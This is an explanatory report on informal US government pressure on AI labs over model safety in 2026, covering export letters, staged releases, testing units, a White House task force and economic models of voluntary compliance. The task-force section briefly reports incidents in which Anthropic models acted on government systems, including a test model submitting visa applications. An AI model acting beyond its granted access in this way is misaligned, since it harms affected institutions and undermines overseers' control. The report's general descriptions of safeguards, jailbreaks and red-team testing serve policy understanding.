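# How government officials and advisers press AI labs over safety through informal channels

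## What counts as informal pressure on an AI lab?

In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied, but said in its launch announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, that such a process should not become the long-term default.

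The announcement describes a request and mentions no legal order, so it is a plain case of informal pressure. Informal pressure is an official's attempt to change a company's conduct without using a binding legal power. The official may be a cabinet secretary, a White House aide, an agency scientist or an adviser on a temporary appointment. AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable general AI models. Officials have used informal pressure to obtain tests, delays and promises about safety from labs.

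Scholars disagree about what should count as informal pressure. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defended the practice for industries that change quickly, but defined it narrowly. An official's statement counts only if it gives "at least some warning of agency action" (quoted in Brito (2014), *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law*), which excludes studies, reports and mere guidelines. Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, includes anything that officials with regulatory power say or do, in public or in private, to convey that they want a company to behave differently. On this view, the official need not mention a penalty, because the power of the state backs the words anyway.

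The wider view fits AI labs better, but it is still slightly too narrow. The June request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office, formally the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Both offices advise the president and do not license models, so a definition limited to regulators would miss them. A wide definition also includes a good deal of ordinary conversation between government and industry, so the term has to stay descriptive and not imply that the contact was improper.

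Americans often call this kind of pressure jawboning, mostly in disputes about free speech. The Knight Institute (2023), a free-speech centre at Columbia University, describes it as informal government efforts to "persuade, cajole, or strong-arm" online platforms into changing their content policies. Courts judge whether jawboning is legal by distinguishing persuasion from coercion.

### Five features of formal regulation

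Formal regulation consists of binding, generally applicable requirements that an authority makes under a stated legal power and that companies can challenge in court. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act sets the usual steps federal agencies follow to make rules. The middle column below is based on summaries of those steps from the Office of the Federal Register and Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025).

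| Feature | Formal rule | Informal request |
|---|---|---|
| Stated legal basis | The agency names the power that Congress gave it | The official need not name one |
| General application | The rule covers every company of the kind it describes | The official chooses the company |
| Public notice | The agency publishes a proposal and takes comments | Often only the official and the company know |
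| Written reasons | The agency explains why it must act and responds to comments | The official may explain by telephone, or not at all |
| Right of appeal | Courts can strike down a rule that exceeds the agency's power | Courts usually have no final decision to review |

The legal basis matters because officials can ask for things they have no power to order. Brito gives an example from telecommunications. In a 2004 speech, Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including the freedom to use any application. The commission then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. Madison River paid $15,000 to end the matter without admitting wrongdoing. Courts later found that the commission lacked the authority to issue internet rules of that type. Brito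 is a determined critic of informal methods, but the example shows how a speech can have the effect of a rule that the law would not have supported.

Rules that apply to every company protect individual companies from being singled out. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made this point in July 2026 when he complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone (S&P Global, 2026).

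Álvarez Ugarte offers a rare count of officials' use of informal channels, drawn from a lawsuit over the Biden administration's dealings with social media companies. The court's decision described 92 events from 2021, of which 67 were emails, calls or meetings and 23 were public statements of some kind. Critics have called that court's account of the facts misleading, and the Supreme Court found the evidence insufficient, but the count shows which channels officials used, not whether they coerced anyone. It includes only two telephone calls, though the true number may well be higher because calls leave little for a court to find.

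A government can also keep its general policy secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10, 2026 that the White House had still not published the voluntary testing framework it had finalised in August.

The Administrative Procedure Act generally lets courts review only "final" agency action, and a telephone call or a warning seldom qualifies. A company that dislikes a request can refuse it and wait for the consequences, but it usually cannot ask a judge to cancel it.

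Formal regulation does not always have all five features. For instance, agencies can skip public comment in an emergency, and some fields of law have their own exemptions. But the more of these features a government action lacks, the more it resembles informal pressure.

### The forms of pressure, from weakest to strongest

At the weak end of informal pressure, an official shares a concern and leaves the company to draw the conclusion. In the 1970s Richard Wiley, another chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wanted broadcasters to keep early-evening television suitable for children. They quickly did so, although Wiley later testified to having merely offered "some thoughts", as Álvarez Ugarte recounts.

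A request goes further because the official names what the government wants the lab to do. The June 2026 approach to OpenAI was a request, since the company knew it was supposed to limit the first release, and the company could in principle have declined.

Officials can also ask a company for a voluntary commitment, a public promise to a government that no law requires the company to make or keep. This is a stronger form of pressure than a simple request because the promise stays on record. Journalists and later officials can quote it if the company breaks it, which they cannot do with an unwritten understanding.

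The next step up is a request backed by a threat. Officials sometimes make the threat in public, as Senator Dianne Feinstein did at a 2017 hearing on election disinformation when she told technology companies that they had to act, "or we will". They also make threats by letter. In January 2010 the Federal Trade Commission wrote to 78 shops that sold "bamboo" clothing and threatened action if the cloth was mislabelled rayon. Brito notes that the letters expressed a concern but showed no evidence that the shops had broken the law.

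A threat to AI labs can be milder in tone. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. In July 2026 a congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary path.

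At the strong end is a private order to one company. Here the official stops asking.

The steps on the scale overlap. The Cato Institute (2022), a libertarian research group, notes that the line between a request and a demand is blurry and that people also dispute what counts as a threat. The scale ranks what the official does, not how much pressure the company feels. A mild question from someone who controls a large contract may move a lab more than an angry speech from a senator with no power over it. A single dispute can also move up the scale. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw a model and issued an order only after the company refused. Anthropic did not mention such a request in its public statement on the day of the order.

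### Why a private order is a borderline case

That order, dated June 12, 2026, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreigners access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It was an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security uses these letters to notify a particular company, confidentially and in writing, that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement takes effect immediately. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the letter lets the bureau avoid the delay of proposing a rule and taking comments.

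The letter is binding, so it does not meet the central condition in the definition of informal pressure. But on the five features, it looks much more like a telephone call than a rule.

The letter's stated legal basis is a statute on temporary controls for emerging technology and a regulation on military-intelligence uses in countries such as China and Russia, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It is doubtful that either power allows a worldwide ban on foreign users. The Commerce Department had long told companies that using software remotely was not an export, and Mayer Brown calls the new reading novel. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the general legal framework was at least plausible on its face.

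The letter did not apply generally, since it named one company and two of its models, and it was issued without public notice. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government routinely keeps such letters private and has often used them for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The public read this one because Bloomberg published it four days later.

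In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and that the government had so far presented its evidence only verbally. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to the commerce secretary to ask for the factual basis for the order, the technical evaluations and the criteria for lifting it. In the same letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the public notice process that the statute requires for new controls on emerging technology.

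The right of appeal is weak because Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary provisions on rule-making and court review. A similar exemption in the previous export law made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable", according to ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure. This weakness applies to general export rules as well as to the private letter. One of Anthropic's customers still sued on June 23, arguing partly that the order exceeded the department's powers.

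A private order therefore has legal force but few of the other features that distinguish regulation from pressure. A lab that has seen a competitor receive one also has reason to take an official's next informal request more seriously.

### Releases, safeguards, jailbreaks and tests

Most disputes between officials and labs concern the release of a model, when customers gain access to it. Customers usually use a lab's best models over the internet, sending text to the lab's servers and receiving a reply, while the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make it up) stay on those servers. The lab can therefore admit a few customers before the rest or switch a model off for everyone within hours, and officials can ask it to do either. It could do neither if it had published the weights, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power could keep running the model.

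Safeguards are the measures a lab uses to stop a model from giving dangerous help or acting harmfully. OpenAI describes several layers for GPT-5.6. Training teaches the model to refuse prohibited requests, such as help with a cyberattack. Separate programs check the answer as the model produces it, and in riskier cases they can pause it until a larger model has reviewed the conversation. OpenAI also looks for suspicious patterns across a customer's account. Tighter safeguards can block legitimate work, because the same technical question may come from an attacker or from someone repairing the system. OpenAI warned customers that this would sometimes happen.

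A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A narrow jailbreak produces some forbidden information in particular circumstances, while a universal one opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic suspects that no lab can currently prevent jailbreaks altogether. If that is right, officials learn little from the discovery of a jailbreak alone and have to judge how serious it is. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* found that in June 2026 government and industry had no shared view of how severe a jailbreak must be to raise an alarm. One unnamed source thought a common standard might have prevented the order to Anthropic.

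In pre-release testing, government or outside experts measure what a model can do and test its safeguards by attacking them, which is known as red-teaming. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tested GPT-5.6 for the government, according to a source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Britain's AI Security Institute took part in the tests of Fable 5.

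Testing in the United States is nominally voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 told agencies to design a framework under which labs could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. A test can be just an exchange of technical findings, but it becomes pressure when a lab believes it cannot safely release the model until the testers are satisfied.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

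- **July 2023:** Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments on AI safety at the White House.
- **October 2023:** President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
- **June 2, 2026:** Trump signed the executive order on voluntary testing before release.
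- **June 12, 2026:** The Commerce Department sent Anthropic the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- **June 26, 2026:** OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The broad release followed on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).
- **July 1, 2026:** News of the end of the export controls on Anthropic's two models appeared in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), which cited the company.
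- **August 2026:** The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework without publishing it.
- **September 25, 2026:** Reuters relayed a report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers, in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).
- **November 8, 2026:** Officials at the Commerce Department's testing unit, by now renamed CAISSI, had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's sources in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

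## Who in the US government talks to the labs, and what power stands behind them?

Seven US offices matter most to AI labs on safety. Only the Commerce Department has used a legal power to restrict a lab's model, which it did by treating access to the model as an export. The other six advise the president, protect government computers or regulate different industries.

| Office | Direct legal power over a lab's model | Other sources of influence |
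|---|---|---|
| Commerce Secretary (Howard Lutnick) and the Bureau of Industry and Security | Can require a licence for exports | Fines and criminal penalties for companies that ignore the requirement |
| CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit | None | Test results that other officials may act on |
| Treasury Secretary (Scott Bessent) | None | Sanctions, bank supervision and reviews of foreign investment in US companies |
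| National Cyber Director (Sean Cairncross) | None | Advises the president and coordinates cyber policy |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy (Michael Kratsios) | None | Advises the president and coordinates science policy |
| National Security Agency | None | Helps set security requirements for classified government systems |
| White House chief of staff (Susie Wiles) | None | Access to the president and authority over White House staff |

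### The Commerce Department

Lutnick signed the June 12 letter that imposed the licence requirement on Anthropic. A company that disobeys such a letter risks heavy fines, and people who deliberately break export law can go to prison for up to 20 years. A week later, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* called the letter effectively a licensing regime that could eventually affect other labs.

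The letter also seems to have helped Lutnick. Unnamed sources told Axios that he had earlier been out of favour, partly because he lacked a firm grasp of his department's jurisdiction. After the letter, a senior official praised him for "fixing a problem", and he led talks at the G7 summit about widening access to advanced models.

It is less clear who decided to send the letter. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) called it a White House directive, although the commerce secretary had signed it. The Commerce Department holds the legal power, but its secretary works for the president. A lab therefore has good reason to listen to a White House aide, even one with no authority to sign such a letter.

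The export power is poorly suited to safety because it controls who may receive a product, and the department has no general power to stop Americans from using a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill whose sponsors include Representative Lori Trahan, would create one. CFO Dive reported that the bill would let the department suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026.

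### How Bessent became a main contact

Bessent had no formal role in AI testing. He became involved because he was concerned about what Mythos, an Anthropic model, could do to the financial sector. Anthropic had first given the model only to selected organisations, to look for security flaws in software. According to Axios, Bessent found that Wiles, a political strategist who had not usually dealt with AI policy, was receptive to his concerns.

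At the time, relations between Anthropic and the administration were poor. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to let the military use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Wiles helped reopen contact, and in April she and other senior officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to discuss Mythos and other matters (Insurance Journal, 2026).

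Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, also used Bessent as its point of contact when it had concerns about safety at Anthropic. One of Axios' sources said that businesses and operators of critical infrastructure trusted him as a "sober actor". Another said that people saw him as "the more reasonable actor" compared with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had openly criticised Anthropic. These descriptions may come from Bessent's allies. Amazon's choice is better evidence of his influence, because it took its concerns to an official whose department does not test AI models.

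David Sacks had stepped back from daily work on AI policy and Sriram Krishnan was about to leave, so influence was passing from these two advisers to a wider group.

Bessent and Wiles still had influence in the autumn. In October, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that both had worked behind the scenes to encourage some oversight, including the voluntary reviews of new models. The Commerce Department manages those reviews, not Bessent or Wiles. The two exert influence by persuading the president and the officials who do have a formal role.

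The Office of Science and Technology Policy is in a similar position. It was one of the two offices behind the June request to OpenAI, and Kratsios has since gained a say in how the government's testers work.

The National Security Agency's influence is the hardest to judge. The agency, which is part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks. This work gives it expertise in what an AI model could do in a cyberattack, but it shares little of the work with the public. A lab may therefore have to take its warnings on trust.

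### The dispute between Bessent and Cairncross

Cairncross had a stronger formal claim than Bessent to lead on AI and cybersecurity. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), his office held two meetings in late April about the security risks of models such as Mythos, one with technology and cyber companies and one with trade groups.

By mid-June Cairncross and Bessent were at odds, according to Axios' sources. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. Bessent and his allies in the White House thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough, and the fight over Anthropic's models made the quarrel worse. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said the two men were "working closely together".

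The two men may have disagreed more about who should lead than about whether the government should examine new models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report describing the June executive order on voluntary testing as a win for both.

Cairncross's office was losing staff at the same time, including its head of policy, Thomas Lind, and a deputy policy official, Alexandra Seymour. Several people told Nextgov/FCW that morale had fallen significantly, partly because people in government and industry had misgivings about how the office was handling AI (*White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency*). The office brought in Steve Casapulla, an infrastructure security official, to take over policy. A lab that had spent months explaining its safeguards to the departing officials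 now had to start again.

Rivalry between offices makes informal pressure harder for a lab to interpret. In the week after the order to Anthropic, Lutnick discussed access to models abroad, while Cairncross and Chris Fall of CAISI each held technical meetings in Washington. None of them could promise what another office would do. Anthropic had been talking to the White House since April, but the Commerce Department still issued its order in June.

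A lab also has little in writing to rely on. In August, White House cyber officials invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to discuss the voluntary testing framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). The companies sent back edits to a draft, but Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the companies involved were essentially working from memory. If two offices describe the framework differently, a lab has no published text to check them against.

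Disagreement among officials can also give a lab more options. Curi describes one camp, including Bessent and Wiles, that favours some oversight, and another, including Sacks and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, that worries about slowing development and reducing competition. A lab that dislikes a request from the first camp could complain to the second. This is risky because the official it bypassed may later have a say over its next model.

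### CAISI: the government's testers

CAISI has more direct technical contact with the labs than most offices, but it has no power to compel them. It examines new models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and labs give it access by agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to agree. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

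The centre is small for this work, with a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026). It has also lacked stable leadership. In April the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has run it on an acting basis since then. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A lab may prefer competent testers to slow or confused ones, especially if it expects officials to ask for tests anyway.

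In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government carried out the new executive order. The *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, first reported the instruction, and Gizmodo's summary names Cairncross as one of the officials who gave it. CAISI could still test models and share results within government. Some officials complained that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

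Publishing reports had been one of the centre's few independent sources of influence. Public reports let customers and outside researchers see what the testers found, and make it harder for officials to exaggerate or ignore a danger. News of the halt came days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models on national security grounds, so the public could not expect a CAISI review to help it judge that decision. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

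The Center for AI Standards and Innovation began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. In September 2026 Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Within two weeks, news stories were calling the unit the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The timing suggests that Trump's instruction led to the change.

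**The move towards the White House.** Two accounts of the centre's new reporting line differ slightly. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information on October 12 that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier.

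On November 8, the Associated Press described an informal reporting line to a White House office, citing two former government officials who knew about the discussions. The first account describes a planned transfer of three people, and the second describes an informal arrangement whose extent is unclear. In both accounts, the White House was gaining more control over the testers.

Critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress findings, perhaps to please the industry. Supporters think the move could bring the centre more attention and possibly more money. The critics have the stronger case as long as the centre's reports stay secret, because outsiders cannot check whether anyone has changed a finding. If the October account is right, Cairncross would also be supervising testers he had helped stop from publishing.

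The new arrangement makes it harder for a lab to tell a technical question from a political request. An engineer at the centre may ask for another week of tests only because the results are unclear. But if the engineer's superiors report to the White House, the lab may reasonably wonder whether the White House wants the delay.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced on social media the "Super Intelligence Force," a task force to bring together the administration's scattered work on AI. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other leaders: Michael from the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and Wiles.

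Bessent now has a formal role in AI policy too. He and Vice President JD Vance are members of the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. The charter started a 120-day term, which runs until about February 12, 2027. Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) described how the leaders divided the work:

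- Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, which is to design a system for labs to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.
- Kupor leads a committee on critical infrastructure.
- Ferguson leads a committee on law enforcement and responsibility.
- Clayton and Cairncross lead a working group on the safety accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September.

The task force also commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risks, with Sacks in charge. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Bloomberg reported.

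The task force's first case concerned Anthropic, which had disclosed incidents in which its models acted on government systems, and one test model had submitted visa applications. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes the administration's response as a more active stance. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders then told all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

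The message is better understood as a request backed by a threat than as a "mandate." No federal law requires labs to report such incidents to the task force, and Clayton's office coordinates intelligence agencies and does not regulate companies. But some members of the group lead agencies that can act against companies.

Clayton said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. This fits the group's general approach, which Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, describes as using current law to make companies behave responsibly. The commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so it might sue a lab that publicly promised an audit and never held one. Curi reports that Kupor and other officials also see a role for securities law. They believe outside audits and direct reports to a company's board have serious legal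 consequences, comparable to those of government oversight. A board that receives a written warning about a model would find it harder to tell investors later that it knew nothing. But both approaches punish companies mainly for misleading people, so they may do little about a lab that is open about its model's dangers.

Kupor defends the lack of new rules by arguing that fixed legislation could quickly become obsolete and have unintended consequences. That is a fair concern in such a fast-changing field, but it does not explain why the government keeps its testing framework secret. Officials could publish a flexible policy and revise it as often as they liked.

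The September accord was a voluntary commitment to audits, internal controls and board oversight, with no deadlines. On December 3 the task force met six of its signatories: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the White House, each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. The companies are to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes softer wording on board oversight, saying the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

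The dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing. However, the commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The task force's term ends less than two weeks after the January deadline, so unless Trump extends it, the group may disband before any auditor reports.

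## Why would a lab agree to something it could refuse?

When OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it publicly justified the step as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", according to teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff much the same, a source told The Information. A delay is the quickest way to a full release only if a company expects trouble from releasing the model to everyone at once.

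Officially, OpenAI didn't need the government's permission to release GPT 5.6. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official pointed out that the president's June 2 order bars mandatory federal licensing of AI models. However, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites a source who claimed that Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can have good reasons to agree to a request it has the right to refuse.

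### What a lab stands to lose or gain

A lab may comply because it fears a binding order. When the White House approached OpenAI, the Commerce Department had just issued one against Anthropic's Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed that order, called Altman about GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had shared its plans with senior officials, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis*. Axios concluded that AI companies now "need to keep the government happy". Fear of an order probably does not explain everything OpenAI did, because a source told Axios that the company was already working with officials on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models.

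Government contracts also give officials influence. An agency that cannot punish a company directly may be able to discourage others from buying its products. Brito writes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends companies warning letters and has sometimes advised government buyers to avoid a company until it fixes the problem. The federal government is the country's largest buyer of prescription drugs, so drug companies often have little choice but to comply. AI labs probably depend less on federal sales, but losing them can also worry private customers that do government work. Anthropic faced this risk in its contract dispute with the Pentagon.

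Labs also need licences and other approvals that have nothing to do with the safety of a model. They may want to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad, take money from a foreign investor or build a power supply. An official can speed up or slow down these decisions without mentioning the model. In environmental policy, the US government has made this kind of trade openly. Innes and Sam (2008) note that companies in a voluntary programme called Performance Track could report less often and get more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. AI labs have no published list of such benefits, so they have to guess whether cooperation will help them with other approvals.

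A lab might also agree in order to stay on good terms with officials who have secret threat information. Intelligence agencies may know which foreign groups are trying to steal the lab's model weights, and the lab cannot buy that knowledge elsewhere. This motive is plausible but hard to confirm, because both the information and any conditions attached to it would be secret.

Refusing an official's request can damage a lab's reputation even when the official has no legal power. If a lab refuses a safety request and its model then helps someone attack a hospital, news coverage will mention the refusal. Altman said on CNBC that a company should be confident in its safety claims "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast". But complying can also harm a lab's reputation. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that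 customers had to get clearance from the US government before they could use GPT-5.6. Customers, especially foreign ones, may not want to depend on a supplier that works this way.

Complying gives a lab some political cover if something goes wrong later. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* points out that a company is harder to blame for a model released with the government's explicit involvement. But this cover may be weak, because the White House official who denied giving OpenAI permission also said that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". After an accident, the government could use that statement to put the whole blame on the lab.

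Finally, the lab may think the official is right. DW, the German broadcaster, explained that the June request arose from concern that advanced models can find software flaws that foreign militaries or intelligence services could exploit. Altman accepted the case for extensive safety testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." After the talks, he said that OpenAI had made many changes, without giving details, and that government testing was good as long as the process was understandable (Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026)).

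Such praise is weak evidence of conviction, because OpenAI will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. Actions a lab takes without being asked are better evidence. Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected partners in April. The Next Web describes the later approach to OpenAI as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. If that description is right, Anthropic chose a staged release without such a request.

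### A numerical example

Some of these reasons can be combined in a simple calculation, using invented figures. Suppose an official asks a lab to delay a model, which would cost the lab $60 million in lost sales. If the lab refuses, it will lose $20 million in goodwill and face a 30% chance of a government order costing it another $400 million.

The expected cost of refusing is 0.3 × $400 million + $20 million = $140 million. This is more than twice the cost of the delay, so a lab that only wants to minimise its expected costs will agree.

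The lab would refuse only if it thought the chance of an order was below 10%. The two choices cost the same at that chance, p, where 400p + 20 = 60.

| Chance of an order after a refusal | Expected cost of refusing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $40 million | Refuse |
| 10% | $60 million | No difference |
| 30% | $140 million | Agree |
| 50% | $220 million | Agree |

If the lab partly agrees with the official, an even weaker threat can be enough. Suppose the delay gives engineers time to fix a flaw that would have cost the lab an expected $15 million. The net cost of the delay falls to $45 million, and the lab will agree if the chance of an order is above 6.25%.

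A power can therefore be effective even if officials rarely use it. In the example, a 15% chance of an order is enough to make the lab agree, even though the government would let most refusals pass. If every lab makes the same calculation, no lab refuses and the government never issues an order. Counting orders would then greatly understate the power's influence.

Another result is that a strong threat can get a lab to accept harmful demands as easily as useful ones, because the lab considers only its own costs and not the benefit to the public. With a 30% chance of an order, it would accept any demand that costs it less than $140 million, whether that is a useful test, a favour for a competitor or the removal of a safeguard. A lab's agreement is therefore poor evidence that the request was a good one.

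*Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (Elhauge, 2016) calls a threat contrived if the threatened action would not have happened had making the threat been impossible. Suppose the Commerce Department has already decided to restrict a model unless the lab fixes a dangerous flaw. Telling the lab beforehand is a warning that gives it a chance to avoid the order. If the department has no independent reason to restrict the model and mentions an order only to get its way on something else, the threat is contrived. The lab may be unable to tell the two apart, especially when the official gives no reasons in writing.

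### Voluntary agreements under threat

Economists have studied this problem mostly in environmental policy, where companies often promise to pollute less than the law allows. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) modelled a regulator and a polluter who negotiate while legislation remains possible. They found that with a single company, there is always some agreement that benefits both sides. A voluntary agreement can be cheaper than a law because the company can choose how to meet the target, so the regulator and the company can share the savings.

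In the model, the company generally agrees to larger pollution cuts when legislation is more likely. If legislation is likely enough, the cuts can reach the best level for society, but this is not guaranteed.

Agreements are harder to reach with several companies, because each may hope that the others will do enough to prevent a law. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) traces this free-rider problem to threats that apply to a whole industry. The June request to OpenAI largely avoided the problem. It concerned one company and one model, so OpenAI could not leave the work to Google. An official who can single out a lab may therefore have more influence than a legislator who can only threaten the whole industry.

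Companies may also act before anyone asks them to. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled companies that restrain themselves to stop the public from campaigning for stricter rules. Campaigning takes time and money, since people have to inform themselves, organise and lobby. If companies clean up enough on their own, the remaining improvement is no longer worth campaigning for.

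The economists tested the idea on American factories' releases of 17 toxic chemicals. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although the government did not regulate these chemicals. States where more people belonged to conservation groups had lower releases, even after the researchers accounted for the possibility that pollution itself makes people join such groups. But membership is only a rough measure of the threat of regulation, and the government also began publishing data on companies' releases in 1987, which may have contributed to the fall.

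AI labs may have had a similar motive for signing the September 2026 safety accord, with bills to regulate them already before Congress. If so, the accord could still be good for the public. In the model, under certain conditions, self-regulation leaves both companies and consumers better off than a lobbying fight over a law would. But the result of that fight is itself weaker than the ideal rule, and self-regulation can be even further from the ideal.

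A stronger threat does not always produce more voluntary action. *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) models an industry that wants to discourage an environmental group from campaigning for a law. The law would require cuts of M, the campaign would cost the group k, and the law would pass with probability p. If the industry has already made voluntary cuts of V, the group can expect to gain p(M − V) by campaigning. The group will not campaign if this gain is no more than k, so the industry needs to make cuts of at least M − k/p.

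Under the formula, the industry has to concede more as the law becomes more likely. The model sets the cost of cuts equal to their square. If M = 0.5, k = 0.05 and the law has a 15% chance of passing, the industry can keep the group out by making a third of the cuts the law would require, which costs less than taking the risk. At 50%, it would have to make 80% of them, so it does nothing and gambles on the law failing. At 90%, with the law nearly certain, it makes almost nine-tenths of the cuts voluntarily.

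Because of this gap in the middle, a lab may readily agree to a modest request from the White House while fighting a bill that has an even chance of passing. The earlier example had no such gap because the official's demand stayed fixed at a $60 million delay.

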